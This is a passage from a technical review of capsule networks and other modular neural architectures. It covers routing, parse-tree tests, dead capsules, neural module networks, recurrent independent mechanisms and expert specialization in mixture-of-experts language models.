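The first stage added nine points on Imagenette. But the redrawing stopped improving after 50 rounds of training, whereas transformers trained in a similar way were still improving after 1,600. Everett and colleagues blame this on their decoder, which also uses a lot of memory.

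The experiments vary the training, the convolutional layers and the patches to redraw. They use a version of self-routing but don't test it against equal couplings. In this version, a capsule sends its output only to capsules at the same place in the image, and the final layer averages the activations over all places. The classifier's capsule layers therefore never check how parts in different places fit together.

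Zhao and Cheng list uses of capsules outside classification: outlining objects, recognizing actions in video, processing three-dimensional shapes and answering questions about images. To save time, the design for video averages votes before routing them. New capsule classifiers, including MSPCaps, were still appearing in 2025.

### Learning parts without labels

In most of these networks, the lower capsules learn only what helps to name the whole object. Some researchers instead tried to find training signals that would favour real parts. Kosiorek, Sabour, Teh and Hinton took this approach in 2019 with the stacked capsule autoencoder, which has two stages:

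1. Part capsules divide the image into parts. Each one has a template, a small learned picture, and infers whether its part is present and in what pose. The network moves, turns and stretches the templates accordingly and assembles them into a copy of the image.
2. A smaller number of object capsules explain the arrangement of the parts. Each object capsule predicts the pose of every part that would belong to it.

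Training maximizes the likelihood of the image given the arranged templates and the likelihood of the part poses given the objects' predictions. Additional terms in the objective favor having only a few capsules active for each image. The model predicts parts from wholes, the reverse of voting in CapsNet. An attention network infers the objects in a single pass, so there is no iterative routing.

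The researchers trained the network without labels, then used labels only to match object capsules to classes. With that matching, the active object capsules identified 98.7% of MNIST digits but only 55% of the photographed house numbers in SVHN. The MNIST result shows that part-whole structure can be enough to separate simple classes. The drop on SVHN suggests that fixed templates are a poor model of photographs, in which the same part varies in colour and texture and appears against a background.

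Flow capsules, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2021, use motion to find the parts of an object. Pixels in the same part tend to move together, so the network trains on pairs of video frames and learns to represent the movement between them as the motion of a few parts. After training, it can pick out the parts in a single still image. Motion helps show where one part ends and another begins, which a class label does not. Mitterreiter and colleagues class both of these designs as attempts to obtain better primary capsules, which leaves open how to build the upper levels of a parse tree.

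In 2021, Hinton proposed GLOM after becoming dissatisfied with capsules that have fixed types. It has no routing. Every location in the image has an identical column of neurons, divided into about five levels that stand for small parts, larger parts, objects and so on. At each level, the column holds a vector that describes whatever is at that location. A location on the nostril would have one vector for the nostril, another for the nose and a third for the face.

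The network repeatedly updates each vector by averaging its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in other columns. The average across columns gives more weight to similar vectors, so vectors that are already alike become more alike. All the locations on the nose should end up with nearly the same vector at the nose level, and all those on the face with nearly the same vector at the face level. These islands of matching vectors are the nodes of the parse tree. The network doesn't have to choose a parent for the nose or reserve a capsule for noses in advance, because the same neurons can describe a headlight in another image.

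Hinton presented GLOM as an idea, not a working system. In 2022, Garau and colleagues published Agglomerator, a network that follows much of the design, and tested it on small-image datasets common in capsule research, including smallNORB and CIFAR-100. *Modern GLOM* returned to the design in 2026 with a five-level hierarchy for faces.

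## Whether capsules come to stand for parts of objects

A capsule network can classify images well even if none of its lower capsules represents anything a person could name, so its accuracy doesn't show what the capsules represent. To find out, researchers have changed the numbers in a capsule to see what happens, recorded when capsules are active and where they send their output, and given a network the correct parts to see whether it had been missing them.

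### What the numbers in a digit capsule control

The best-known evidence in favour of capsules comes from an experiment on CapsNet's output layer. Sabour and colleagues took the 16 numbers in the capsule for the correct digit, changed one of them in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to 0.25, and had the decoder redraw the digit at each step. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness, skew, or one local feature. In the capsule for 6, for example, one number controlled the length of the upper stroke and another controlled the size of the loop.

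*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, took such results to mean that "a capsule encoded a specific semantic concept". That is true of digit capsules, but the concept comes from the training labels. The margin loss ties each capsule to its digit, and the reconstruction loss makes its 16 numbers describe how that digit was written. The experiment did not examine the primary capsules, which were supposed to find the parts.

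Even for digit capsules, the evidence is limited. The ten capsules contain 160 numbers, and the published figure shows six of them, two of which each change two properties at once, such as scale and thickness. Routing does not seem to be the reason the numbers represent properties, since Gu and colleagues later found that they corresponded more neatly to single properties in a network without routing.

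The decoder's pictures can also mislead. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018), in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, started from random pixels and adjusted them until a chosen capsule became active. In a capsule network with the 2017 routing, trained on images of clothing, a few isolated pixels could activate an output capsule. In a network of their own design, the capsule for sneakers responded to arbitrary inputs, apparently as a "none of the above" class, which the decoder's reconstructions had hidden.

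### How Mitterreiter and colleagues tested the parse tree

Mitterreiter and colleagues examined the lower capsules directly. They tested two assumptions behind the parse tree:

- Each active capsule represents an entity in the image, and a change of viewpoint does not affect whether it is active.
- Lower capsules represent parts, higher capsules represent wholes, and the couplings show which part belongs to which whole in a given image.

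They trained 121 architectures, 81 on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had between one and eight routing layers, and the largest used all 48 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor. They trained the digit networks on ordinary MNIST digits until the networks reached 99.2% accuracy, then tested them on affNIST.

If the couplings describe the contents of an image, they should change when the contents change. To measure this, Mitterreiter and colleagues took one lower capsule at a time and calculated the standard deviation of each of its couplings across all the images. They compared the result with a perfect router, which sends the capsule's whole output to a single parent for each image and uses every parent equally often. With ten parents, a perfect router sets a given coupling to 1 for a tenth of the images and to 0 for the rest, which gives a standard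 deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3

A capsule whose couplings have an observed standard deviation of 0.1 therefore scores one third. Multiplying the score by the number of parents gives the paper's "expected number of targets", here 3.3.

The main example has five layers of capsules, with 16 capsules in each of the first four layers and ten in the last. The table shows averages over ten trained copies. Dead capsules, whose output stays near zero for every image, do not count as possible parents.

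| Capsule layer | Active capsules per image | Dead capsules | Routing diversity (perfect = 1) | Expected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16.0 of 16 | 0% | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11.2 of 16 | 7% | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.6 of 16 | 56% | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 of 16 | 63% | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 5 (digits) | 3.1 of 10 | 0% | – | – |

### What the couplings show

Capsules in the second and third layers have fewer than two expected targets. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing there is almost static, so an active capsule's parent is mostly predetermined. They attribute the higher figure in the fourth layer to the labels, which act directly on the layer above. On CIFAR-10, a similar network with 32 capsules per layer had 1.4 and 1.6 expected targets in its second and third layers.

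The number of targets is an index, not a literal count. A capsule that always used the same parent would score 0, and one that alternated evenly between two of seven parents would score 2.9. A score of 1.7 therefore means that the couplings vary less than they would if the capsule alternated evenly between two parents.

Dead capsules also account for much of the missing variety, which is a simpler explanation for the low scores than rigid routing. Diversity is about the same in the first three layers, at 0.25 to 0.30. The main difference is that a capsule in the first layer has about 15 living parents, while capsules in the second and third layers have six or seven.

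Static routing is sometimes correct. A capsule that detected only noses should always send its output to the face capsule, and it would score 0. But digits share strokes, and a loop can belong to a 6, an 8 or a 9, so a capsule for loops should change parents from one image to another. Low diversity is therefore good evidence against a parse tree in this test, although it would be weaker evidence in a network where each part belonged to only one kind of whole.

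### Whether the capsules detect anything in particular

A primary capsule should have a long output only when its part is present. In these networks, all 16 primary capsules were active for every image, with an average output length of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. They therefore do not represent parts that some digits have and others lack. Any information that distinguishes one digit from another must be in the direction of their outputs.

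The viewpoint test compared the lengths of each capsule's outputs for a set of images with those for transformed versions of the images. A capsule that met the first assumption would score 1. Scores fell in every intermediate layer as the rotation, shear, change of size or shift became stronger.

Mitterreiter and colleagues found the same decline in the original CapsNet, but it is less damaging there. Each primary capsule in CapsNet covers only part of the image, and Sabour and colleagues intended the choice of active capsule to indicate the position of a small part. Moving a stroke should therefore switch one capsule off and another on. This explanation does not apply to the newer networks, because each of their primary capsules covers the whole image.

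Some networks have fewer live capsules in their higher layers than there are digits. In the best digit network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead. The network still classified 84% of affNIST correctly, so the other three capsules had to carry nearly all the information about ten digits. Labelling any of the three as a single part or digit would almost certainly be wrong.

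### Why a dead capsule stays dead

The explanation starts from the formula for a vote, ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ, where uᵢ is the output of lower capsule i and Wᵢⱼ is its matrix for parent j. Let gᵢⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that vote, which shows how the vote should change to reduce the loss. The chain rule then gives two more gradients:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ uᵢᵀ

∂L/∂uᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼᵀ gᵢⱼ

The gradient for a capsule's matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to the matrices. If the output is close to zero, the matrices hardly change. If the matrices are also close to zero, the layers below receive almost no signal to make the output longer. If both are exactly zero, they stay at zero.

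Suppose a capsule has a single output number and a single outgoing weight, gᵢⱼ is −1, and the step size is 0.1. If the output and the weight are both 0.5, the gradient descent step for each is an increase of 0.05. If both are 0.001, the step for each is an increase of only 0.0001.

Output capsules avoid this problem because the margin loss acts on them directly. If a digit is present and its capsule has length ‖v‖, the gradient has size 2 × (0.9 − ‖v‖), which is 1.78 for a capsule of length 0.01. Shorter capsules therefore get a stronger push to grow, which explains why the networks in the table lost none of their digit capsules.

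CapsNet's squashing function makes the problem worse by shrinking short vectors almost to nothing. But Mitterreiter and colleagues used the function from Efficient-CapsNet, which shrinks short vectors less, and still lost most of the capsules in the upper hidden layers.

The proof is exact only for capsules whose length is zero. It shows that such a capsule cannot recover, but not that training must drive capsules to zero. The researchers also used the Adam optimizer, which scales up the updates for weights with persistently small gradients, so a capsule with a small but nonzero length might have recovered. The rest of the evidence is observational. The researchers recorded capsule lengths throughout training and found that once a capsule's length fell to zero, it stayed there.

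### Equal couplings against learned ones

Dead capsules waste parameters, so Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks with equal couplings, which use every capsule. They reported accuracy with and without routing for the 21 best architectures on each dataset. On affNIST, accuracy was higher with equal couplings for all 21, by three to eight percentage points. The best networks with routing scored 88%, and the same architectures scored 92% without it.

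In their own CIFAR-10 figures, routing did better than equal couplings in 19 of the 21 architectures and tied in the other two, although they write that equal couplings did better there too. Routing's lead was mostly one to three points in networks with one or two routing layers. Three of the deeper networks scored 66% to 76% with routing and 13% to 21% with equal couplings, where guessing would give 10%. Those three seem not to have trained properly with equal couplings, possibly because routing supplies some of the nonlinearity that a deep capsule network needs.

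Routing therefore hurt accuracy on transformed digits (affNIST) and helped on photographs (CIFAR-10). Both results are weak evidence about parse trees, since the CIFAR-10 networks in which routing helped had just as many dead capsules and similarly static couplings. As the number of routing layers rose from one to six, the best accuracy fell from 88% to 83% on affNIST and from 78% to 43% on CIFAR-10.

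### Other measurements of the couplings

Peer and colleagues had already measured how close the couplings come to a tree. Their score is

T = 1 − H / log J

where H is the average entropy of a lower capsule's couplings, a measure of how evenly it spreads its output, and J is the number of parents. T is 1 if each capsule has a single parent and 0 if it divides its output equally.

CapsNet's routing scored about 0.02 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and smallNORB. With ten parents, a capsule would get that score if it sent 20% of its output to one parent and about 9% to each of the others. EM routing scored between 0.23 and 0.31. With both methods, capsule activity varied about as much among images of one class as among images of all classes, so it did not clearly depend on what the image showed.

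Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, counted the different parse trees a capsule network produced for the 10,000 MNIST test images. To get each image's tree, they rounded the couplings between capsules to a few levels and recorded the pattern of couplings to the predicted digit. They found 8,147 different trees, far too many for a person to learn from. When they removed about 86% of the network's weights during training, the number fell below 800 with no loss of accuracy.

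This can be consistent with the finding that routing is almost static, because the original CapsNet has 1,152 primary capsules and a small change in the coupling of any one of them creates a new pattern. Handwriting also varies, so even a correct parse tree would differ between images if it recorded the position of every stroke.

Having fewer patterns does not necessarily make them better, since equal couplings, as Renzulli and colleagues point out, give the simplest result, a single pattern that contains no information about parts. They overlaid the images that shared a pattern and saw common strokes and rotations, but did not measure how well these matched real parts. The simplification also disappeared when they trained the network with CapsNet's decoder.

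### Capsules trained without labels

Hidden capsules have no labels of their own. In *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better*, Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018) studied what happens when the output capsules have no labels either. They removed the margin loss and let the decoder use all the capsules at once, so the network was trained only to reconstruct the image.

The network redrew digits well, but its capsules stopped specializing. Every capsule contributed a little to every image, and removing any one made little difference. Adjusting a number in one capsule caused small, scattered changes instead of altering the digit's width or skew. The couplings also became nearly equal. Rawlinson and colleagues concluded that hidden layers in a deep capsule network would probably degenerate in the same way, because the influence of the labels weakens with distance from the output. Mitterreiter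 and colleagues' networks did fail in the hidden layers, but differently, as a few capsules stayed active while the others became inactive.

Capsules specialized again when the researchers forced them to. They ranked 16 capsules by the support each received from routing and multiplied their outputs by a factor that fell quickly with rank, from 1 for the first capsule to 0.45 for the second and 0.20 for the third. At first, the same few capsules ranked highest for every image, so the researchers boosted rarely used capsules until each ranked first for roughly 4% to 10% of images.

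With competition, the capsules responded to different images, and changing their numbers produced smooth changes in the digits. But they did not divide the images by digit, or necessarily by any other category that has a name. Changing one number in some capsules turned a 3 into a 5 or a 6 into a 2, while other capsules opened and closed loops.

Rawlinson and colleagues also reported 90% accuracy on affNIST, compared with CapsNet's 79%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. They attached a separate classifier to the capsules and trained it on labelled affNIST images, which CapsNet never saw. When they trained the classifier only on MNIST, accuracy on affNIST was 17%. A more useful comparison is with their own network without forced competition, which reached 61% when its classifier was trained on affNIST. Specialized capsules preserved more information about transformed digits,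 but the classifier needed training on such digits to use it.

Two other studies report specialization without labels. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) used a different training method and generated four images from each of 20 hidden capsules. Each capsule seemed to produce its own kind of object. The paper shows all 80 images rather than a selection, but it doesn't measure how exclusive each capsule's role was.

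*3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018) has stronger evidence because it includes a control. Its network reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from sets of points on their surfaces. The researchers coloured the points produced by ten randomly chosen capsules and found that each capsule covered a local region of the shape. When they replaced the routing with a simple layer, the regions spread out across the shape and the reconstructions got worse. Routing therefore seems to help capsules divide up a shape. However, the regions did not always match the parts that people had marked, and the researchers compared the regions with and without routing by looking at pictures.

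### Claims that capsules explain decisions

Several papers present capsule networks as easier to interpret than other networks. Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, argue that routing leaves a "relevance path" from the parts to the decision. As an illustration, they describe a network that finds all the features of a face but rejects the image because the poses disagree, but their experiments used only handwritten digits.

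In those experiments, Shahroudnejad and colleagues gave each digit capsule two numbers and varied them as in the 2017 test. Thickness and shape changed together. In all but one of the errors among 1,000 test images, the correct digit had the second-longest capsule. This helps identify a likely alternative answer, but any classifier that ranks its classes can do the same. They did not trace a path through the primary capsules or check whether any of these capsules corresponded to a part.

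*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020) states that primary capsules represent object parts, such as a cat's eyes and nose, and bases its explanations on that premise. If the premise is false, the explanations may still highlight useful regions of an image, but they do not show that the network recognized an eye.

*iCaps* (Jung, Lee, Yi and Yoon, 2020) found that a class capsule in existing networks also contains information irrelevant to classification, and that the entities its numbers represent overlap. The paper added training terms to separate them, which implies that grouping the neurons had not been enough.

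Medical researchers have taken a more direct approach by assigning each capsule an attribute to represent. LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, trained capsules to predict visual attributes of possible lung cancers, using radiologists' scores from more than 1,000 scans. The network then used those capsules to predict malignancy. Proto-Caps, a later system, also assigns each capsule a predefined attribute and shows typical examples of it. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that its accuracy averaged 92% for the attributes and was 93% for the diagnosis.

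Researchers can test what each capsule in these systems represents by comparing its prediction with a radiologist's score. But the capsules get their meaning from the labels, as CapsNet's digit capsules do. LaLonde and colleagues also let a lower capsule contribute independently to several attributes. This suits properties of a single object but abandons the rule that each part has one parent.

Peer and colleagues tried to obtain interpretable hidden capsules without labelling them. They designed a routing method that strengthens the link to the best-matching parent and trained the network on adversarial images. The network's T score was about 0.48. Some of the pictures that activated individual hidden capsules looked like parts of clothing, including a garment's body without sleeves, which the network used for five classes. Others showed a whole bag or T-shirt. The paper shows only six of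 the 32 hidden capsules, so it is unclear how many had such roles. It also does not test the new routing and the adversarial training separately for this effect, so it is unclear which change produced these roles.

### Giving the network the parts

Most image datasets do not record the parts in each picture, which makes it hard to check whether a network has found them. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, built a dataset where the parts are known. A program draws lines that form characters, which in turn form words, and records the type and pose of each.

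They divided the task into finding parts in an image and finding wholes from those parts. When they trained CapsNet and a small modern convolutional network to classify the images, the convolutional network needed fewer examples. They then trained another network to predict the true parts and gave its internal features to both classifiers in place of the images. Both classifiers improved, CapsNet much more, and ended up about equally accurate.

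If CapsNet's primary capsules had already represented the parts, supplying them should have made less difference. Levi and van der Wilk did not inspect individual capsules, and the supplied features came from training on 60,000 images with known parts, so any network would probably have improved somewhat. But the convolutional network received the same help. They conclude that CapsNet's main difficulty is finding parts in images, and that it is no better than a convolutional network at combining them.

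A transformer for unordered sets inferred characters from true lines far better than the other designs tested. With at least two attention layers, its error was less than a tenth of theirs. A network can therefore learn to recognize wholes from parts without capsules.

### Whether the failure belongs to one design

Defenders of capsules can reply that these tests show a failure of CapsNet, not of the general idea. Mitterreiter and colleagues partly agree. They studied the 2017 routing because it was the most widely used, and acknowledge that without a formal definition, it is hard to decide which later designs count as capsule networks. They conclude that CapsNet "is not a sufficient implementation of the capsule idea". They expect other designs that use the same softmax to have similar problems, but did not test them.

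Their networks also had far fewer primary capsules than the original, each covering the whole image, and ran ten routing passes instead of three. More passes strengthen whichever parent is ahead, which may have left the others with little input. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* reports better accuracy when training starts with one pass and adds another only when progress stalls, and suggests that many passes from the start make the network overconfident about links it has not yet learned. Nobody has repeated the parse-tree tests on networks trained this way.

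The reply is weaker for the wider family of capsule classifiers. EM routing also failed to make capsule activity depend on the class of the image, and *Vanishing Activations* found dead capsules with that method and two others. The designs with better evidence of learning parts without labels, such as the three-dimensional network and the stacked capsule autoencoder, are trained to reconstruct their inputs. This makes each capsule account for some of the input, which training on class labels does not. Even so, *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019) reports that the model did poorly on CIFAR-10 because it cannot represent backgrounds.

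Removing the routing does not guarantee success either. *Modern GLOM* criticizes capsule-style hierarchies because errors in assigning parts to wholes build up from layer to layer, and the representations of different wholes tend to become identical in higher layers. An earlier design by the same researchers had no routing of that kind, but it also collapsed when it was used to represent several levels of a hierarchy at once. *Modern GLOM* leaves quantitative results for the new version to a later paper.

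## Other architectures with modules fixed in advance

In capsule networks, training determines the roles of the hidden capsules. Other architectures also fix the boundaries of their modules in advance, but they vary in how strictly they separate the modules and how much of each module's role they specify. Räuker and colleagues call an explicitly modular architecture "hard" modularity. In a "softer" form, modules are connected but must compete for access to information.

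### Separate branches

The strictest separation divides a network into branches with no connections between them, as in several layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two graphics processors because it did not fit in the memory of one. Each processor held half of the detectors, and in these layers a detector received input only from its own half. In the first layer, one half became largely insensitive to colour, while the other responded mainly to colour. The same split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the halves could swap roles.

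The design did not assign colour to either half. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) describes similar groupings in InceptionV1, a later image classifier, where detectors for related features tend to gather in the same branch. Its branches use detectors of different sizes, which may explain part of the grouping. Separate wiring can lead parts of a network to specialise, but researchers had to inspect the trained networks to find out what each part did.

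### Neural module networks

Neural module networks, which Andreas, Rohrbach, Darrell and Klein published in 2016, give each module a name and an intended operation. They answer questions about images. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the process is roughly as follows:

1. A parser analyses the grammar of the question and turns it into a small program.
2. Following the program, one module marks the circles in the image, another shifts the marked area upwards, a third marks the red shapes, and a fourth keeps the overlap.
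3. A final module turns the overlap into "yes" or "no".

A module uses the same weights in every question that needs it. Before the final answer, modules pass each other only maps of marked regions, so they are strictly separated, and the program keeps them from competing. The program also specifies each module's intended meaning, but training compares only the final answer with the correct one. The loss is therefore just as low if the module for circles marks the wrong regions and a later module compensates.

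In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether modules perform the tasks they are named for. They compared the modules' intermediate outputs with the correct ones on two datasets, one of statements about pairs of photographs and one of questions about paragraphs of text. The outputs did not match the named tasks, partly because some modules were too powerful. A counting module with many weights of its own can compensate for a module that finds the wrong objects, whereas one that only adds up the marked regions cannot.

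The modules' names described what the designers intended them to do, but training had to make the modules do it. When the researchers used simpler modules and trained them on examples of correct intermediate outputs, the modules' behavior matched their names much more closely, and accuracy fell only slightly.

### Recurrent independent mechanisms

Recurrent independent mechanisms, which Goyal, Lamb and colleagues introduced in 2019, rely on competition instead of names. They process sequences such as the frames of a video. Each module has its own weights and a memory that it carries from one step to the next. At each step:

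1. Every module divides its attention between the current input and a blank placeholder.
2. The modules that give the placeholder the least attention become active. The designer fixes how many.
3. Active modules update their memories and can read from the other modules. The rest keep their memories unchanged.

This is soft modularity because the modules can exchange information, but only the winners process the input. No label or program assigns a module its task. In one test, the network had to remember a string of digits across a long blank stretch and then repeat the digits. After training on blank stretches of 50 steps, it also succeeded with 200 steps, while ordinary recurrent networks failed. The pattern of active modules changed during the blank stretch.

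The result shows that the design protects memories from irrelevant input. However, inactive modules keep their memories by design, so the network could pass this test without each module having an identifiable function.

### Mixtures of experts: from competition to load balancing

In a mixture of experts, the modules are separate networks called experts, and a router decides how much each one contributes. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton published the original version in 1991. They saw that the loss function determines whether the experts cooperate or compete. Let d be the target, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ the share the router gives it. An obvious loss compares the target with the blended output:

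E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

The 1991 paper preferred a loss that compares the target with each expert separately:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½ ‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Suppose the target is 3, two experts output 2.5 and 0, and each has a share of 0.5. The blend is 1.25, which is 1.75 too low. The first loss therefore pushes both experts up equally hard, and the better one may overshoot 3 to make up for the other. With the second loss, the push on each expert is its own error multiplied by its responsibility for the example:

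hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½ ‖d − oᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½ ‖d − oⱼ‖²)

The responsibilities here are 0.988 and 0.012, so the pushes are 0.49 and 0.04. The better expert learns this example, and the other remains available to learn different ones. On a vowel-recognition task, the system divided the problem into subtasks simple enough for very small experts to solve.

All the experts run on every input in this version. In 2017, Shazeer, Hinton and colleagues used a sparse version that runs only a few. Large language models now use it in place of a transformer's feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form. The router multiplies the token's internal vector x by a matrix W to get one logit per expert, turns the logits into shares with the softmax function, and keeps the k largest:

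gᵢ(x) = softmaxᵢ(Wx)

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that many of the studies below examine, has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight per token. Its router chooses the eight before any expert has run, unlike in routing by agreement. Experts in the same layer have no connections to one another, which is hard separation, but they compete for tokens. The layer adds the chosen experts' outputs into a single vector and passes it to the next layer. The training loss depends on those outputs only through their sum, so experts chosen for the same token cooperate, as they would under the first of the 1991 losses.

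An expert that the router chooses often gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens. The result can be collapse, in which a few experts do nearly everything. Most designs prevent this with a load-balancing term. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use a common form:

L = n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average share before selection. With four experts and one expert per token, equal use gives a value of 1, and sending every token to one expert with certainty gives 4.

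This term rewards only equal use of the experts, so a router that distributed tokens evenly at random would satisfy it. It can also hinder specialization, because a small training batch contains text from only a few documents, and balancing the load within it requires spreading each document's tokens over all the experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain a related effect mathematically. They write each token's internal vector as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξᵢ is what distinguishes each one. They prove, for a simplified loss and small logits, that balancing makes Wμ nearly the same number for every expert. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the shares nor the top k, so μ has little effect on routing. If a batch contains only medical text, μ may include the fact that the text is medical. They found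 signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but not in two models that balance the load without a balancing loss.

### What experts in language models specialize in

Developers of early open models disagreed about what their experts specialise in. OLMoE's and DeepSeek's developers reported experts that favour topics, while Mixtral's and OpenMoE's found that routing follows syntax or individual tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that both views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas.

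In 12 models, they first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 58 concepts from the activity of one to 64 neurons. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real cases found, and has a maximum of 1. One neuron was often nearly as good as many in mixtures of experts, but often did poorly in dense models, which have no separate experts. OLMoE also beat a dense model with seven times as many active parameters.

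This comparison may favour the experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert in the whole model and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contained the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would score 0.95.

To label each whole expert, a language model read the 20 passages on which that expert changed the network's internal state most and wrote a one-sentence description. Another model then judged whether the label fitted each of 20 passages, ten where the expert was active and ten where other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8. They described tasks such as completing chemical suffixes or continuing a phrase after "and", although one expert mainly handled patent and legal text.

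Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to trigger 30 of OLMoE's experts. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the relevant expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences meant for other experts, it was absent from the top eight 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% expected by chance. The labels help predict when an expert is active, but in this test the researchers did not remove experts to see what the model lost.

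Another of their measures compares the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger when they divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters than into ten. They took this as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks, but finer categories tend to raise this score anyway, because merging categories can only hide differences.

#### Several unrelated jobs per expert

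Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert covers many narrow, largely unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, each ideally representing one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. All 20 should fall into one cluster if the expert has a single topic, while 20 features chosen at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters.

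In the deepest layers tested, the averages were 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". With 50 clusters, a broad field such as medicine could occupy more than one, so the count somewhat overstates how mixed each expert's topics are, but combinations like code and spices do not look like parts of one field. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere.

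Lasy and colleagues also tested labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method, which averaged only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Their own labels, which list several topics per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. Herbst and colleagues' original scores above 0.8 came from an easier test. Half of its examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, and the positive examples were passages where the expert had its strongest effect. Lasy and colleagues counted any passage in which the router chose the expert as a positive example. Only 15% of their examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26. They also told the judging model to be stricter.

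The two findings are compatible because a short label can describe what an expert does at its strongest but not apply to most of the tokens it processes. Even the better labels leave much unexplained, since only about 47% of the positive predictions for gpt-oss-20b were right.

#### Routing that does not follow the topic

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick trace expert specialization to the vectors that enter the router. The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar logits and tend to go to the same experts. In five models, texts with similar vectors used similar experts, and mathematical text often differed from general web text in both its vectors and its experts. They also found that a word's experts changed less with context in early layers than in later ones, which may explain why some researchers see routing by token and others see routing by context.

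Finer patterns were harder to interpret. One study took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems and measured which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. This suggests that routing depends on how a solution is written as well as on what it is about. But every problem was mathematical, so the test could not rule out experts that specialise in mathematics as a whole.

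In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts while reading an exam question as it did while reading an article about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged only when the model began to write an answer. Studies that record routing only during reading can therefore miss differences.

This affects the finding in *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) that a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer serves every subject. The researchers grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine fields. In three models, the committees took between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight in the layers reported in detail. The committees appeared to handle question words, articles and other common structure, while technical terms went to varying experts. However, the researchers by default recorded routing at the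 last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few words, which would make different subjects look alike.

Disabling the committee in one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers the paper highlights, and the model often gave no answer. The committee clearly matters, but no equally busy group of other experts was disabled for comparison, so it is unclear whether the damage came from losing the committee's particular role or from losing so much computation.

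#### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked below the level of experts. They gave six models samples of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and scored each neuron's contribution to each sample:

Iᵢ = √( Σₜ (p(t) aᵢ(t))² ) · ‖wᵢ‖

For token t, p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert and aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activity. The last factor is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and two samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

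Since the score includes the router's weight, neurons could enter the top set just because the router gave their expert a high weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if two samples used the same experts but random neurons within them. The observed overlap was 22 to 40 points higher, so the samples shared particular neurons as well as experts. Format also affected the overlap, as multiple-choice and free-text samples of similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

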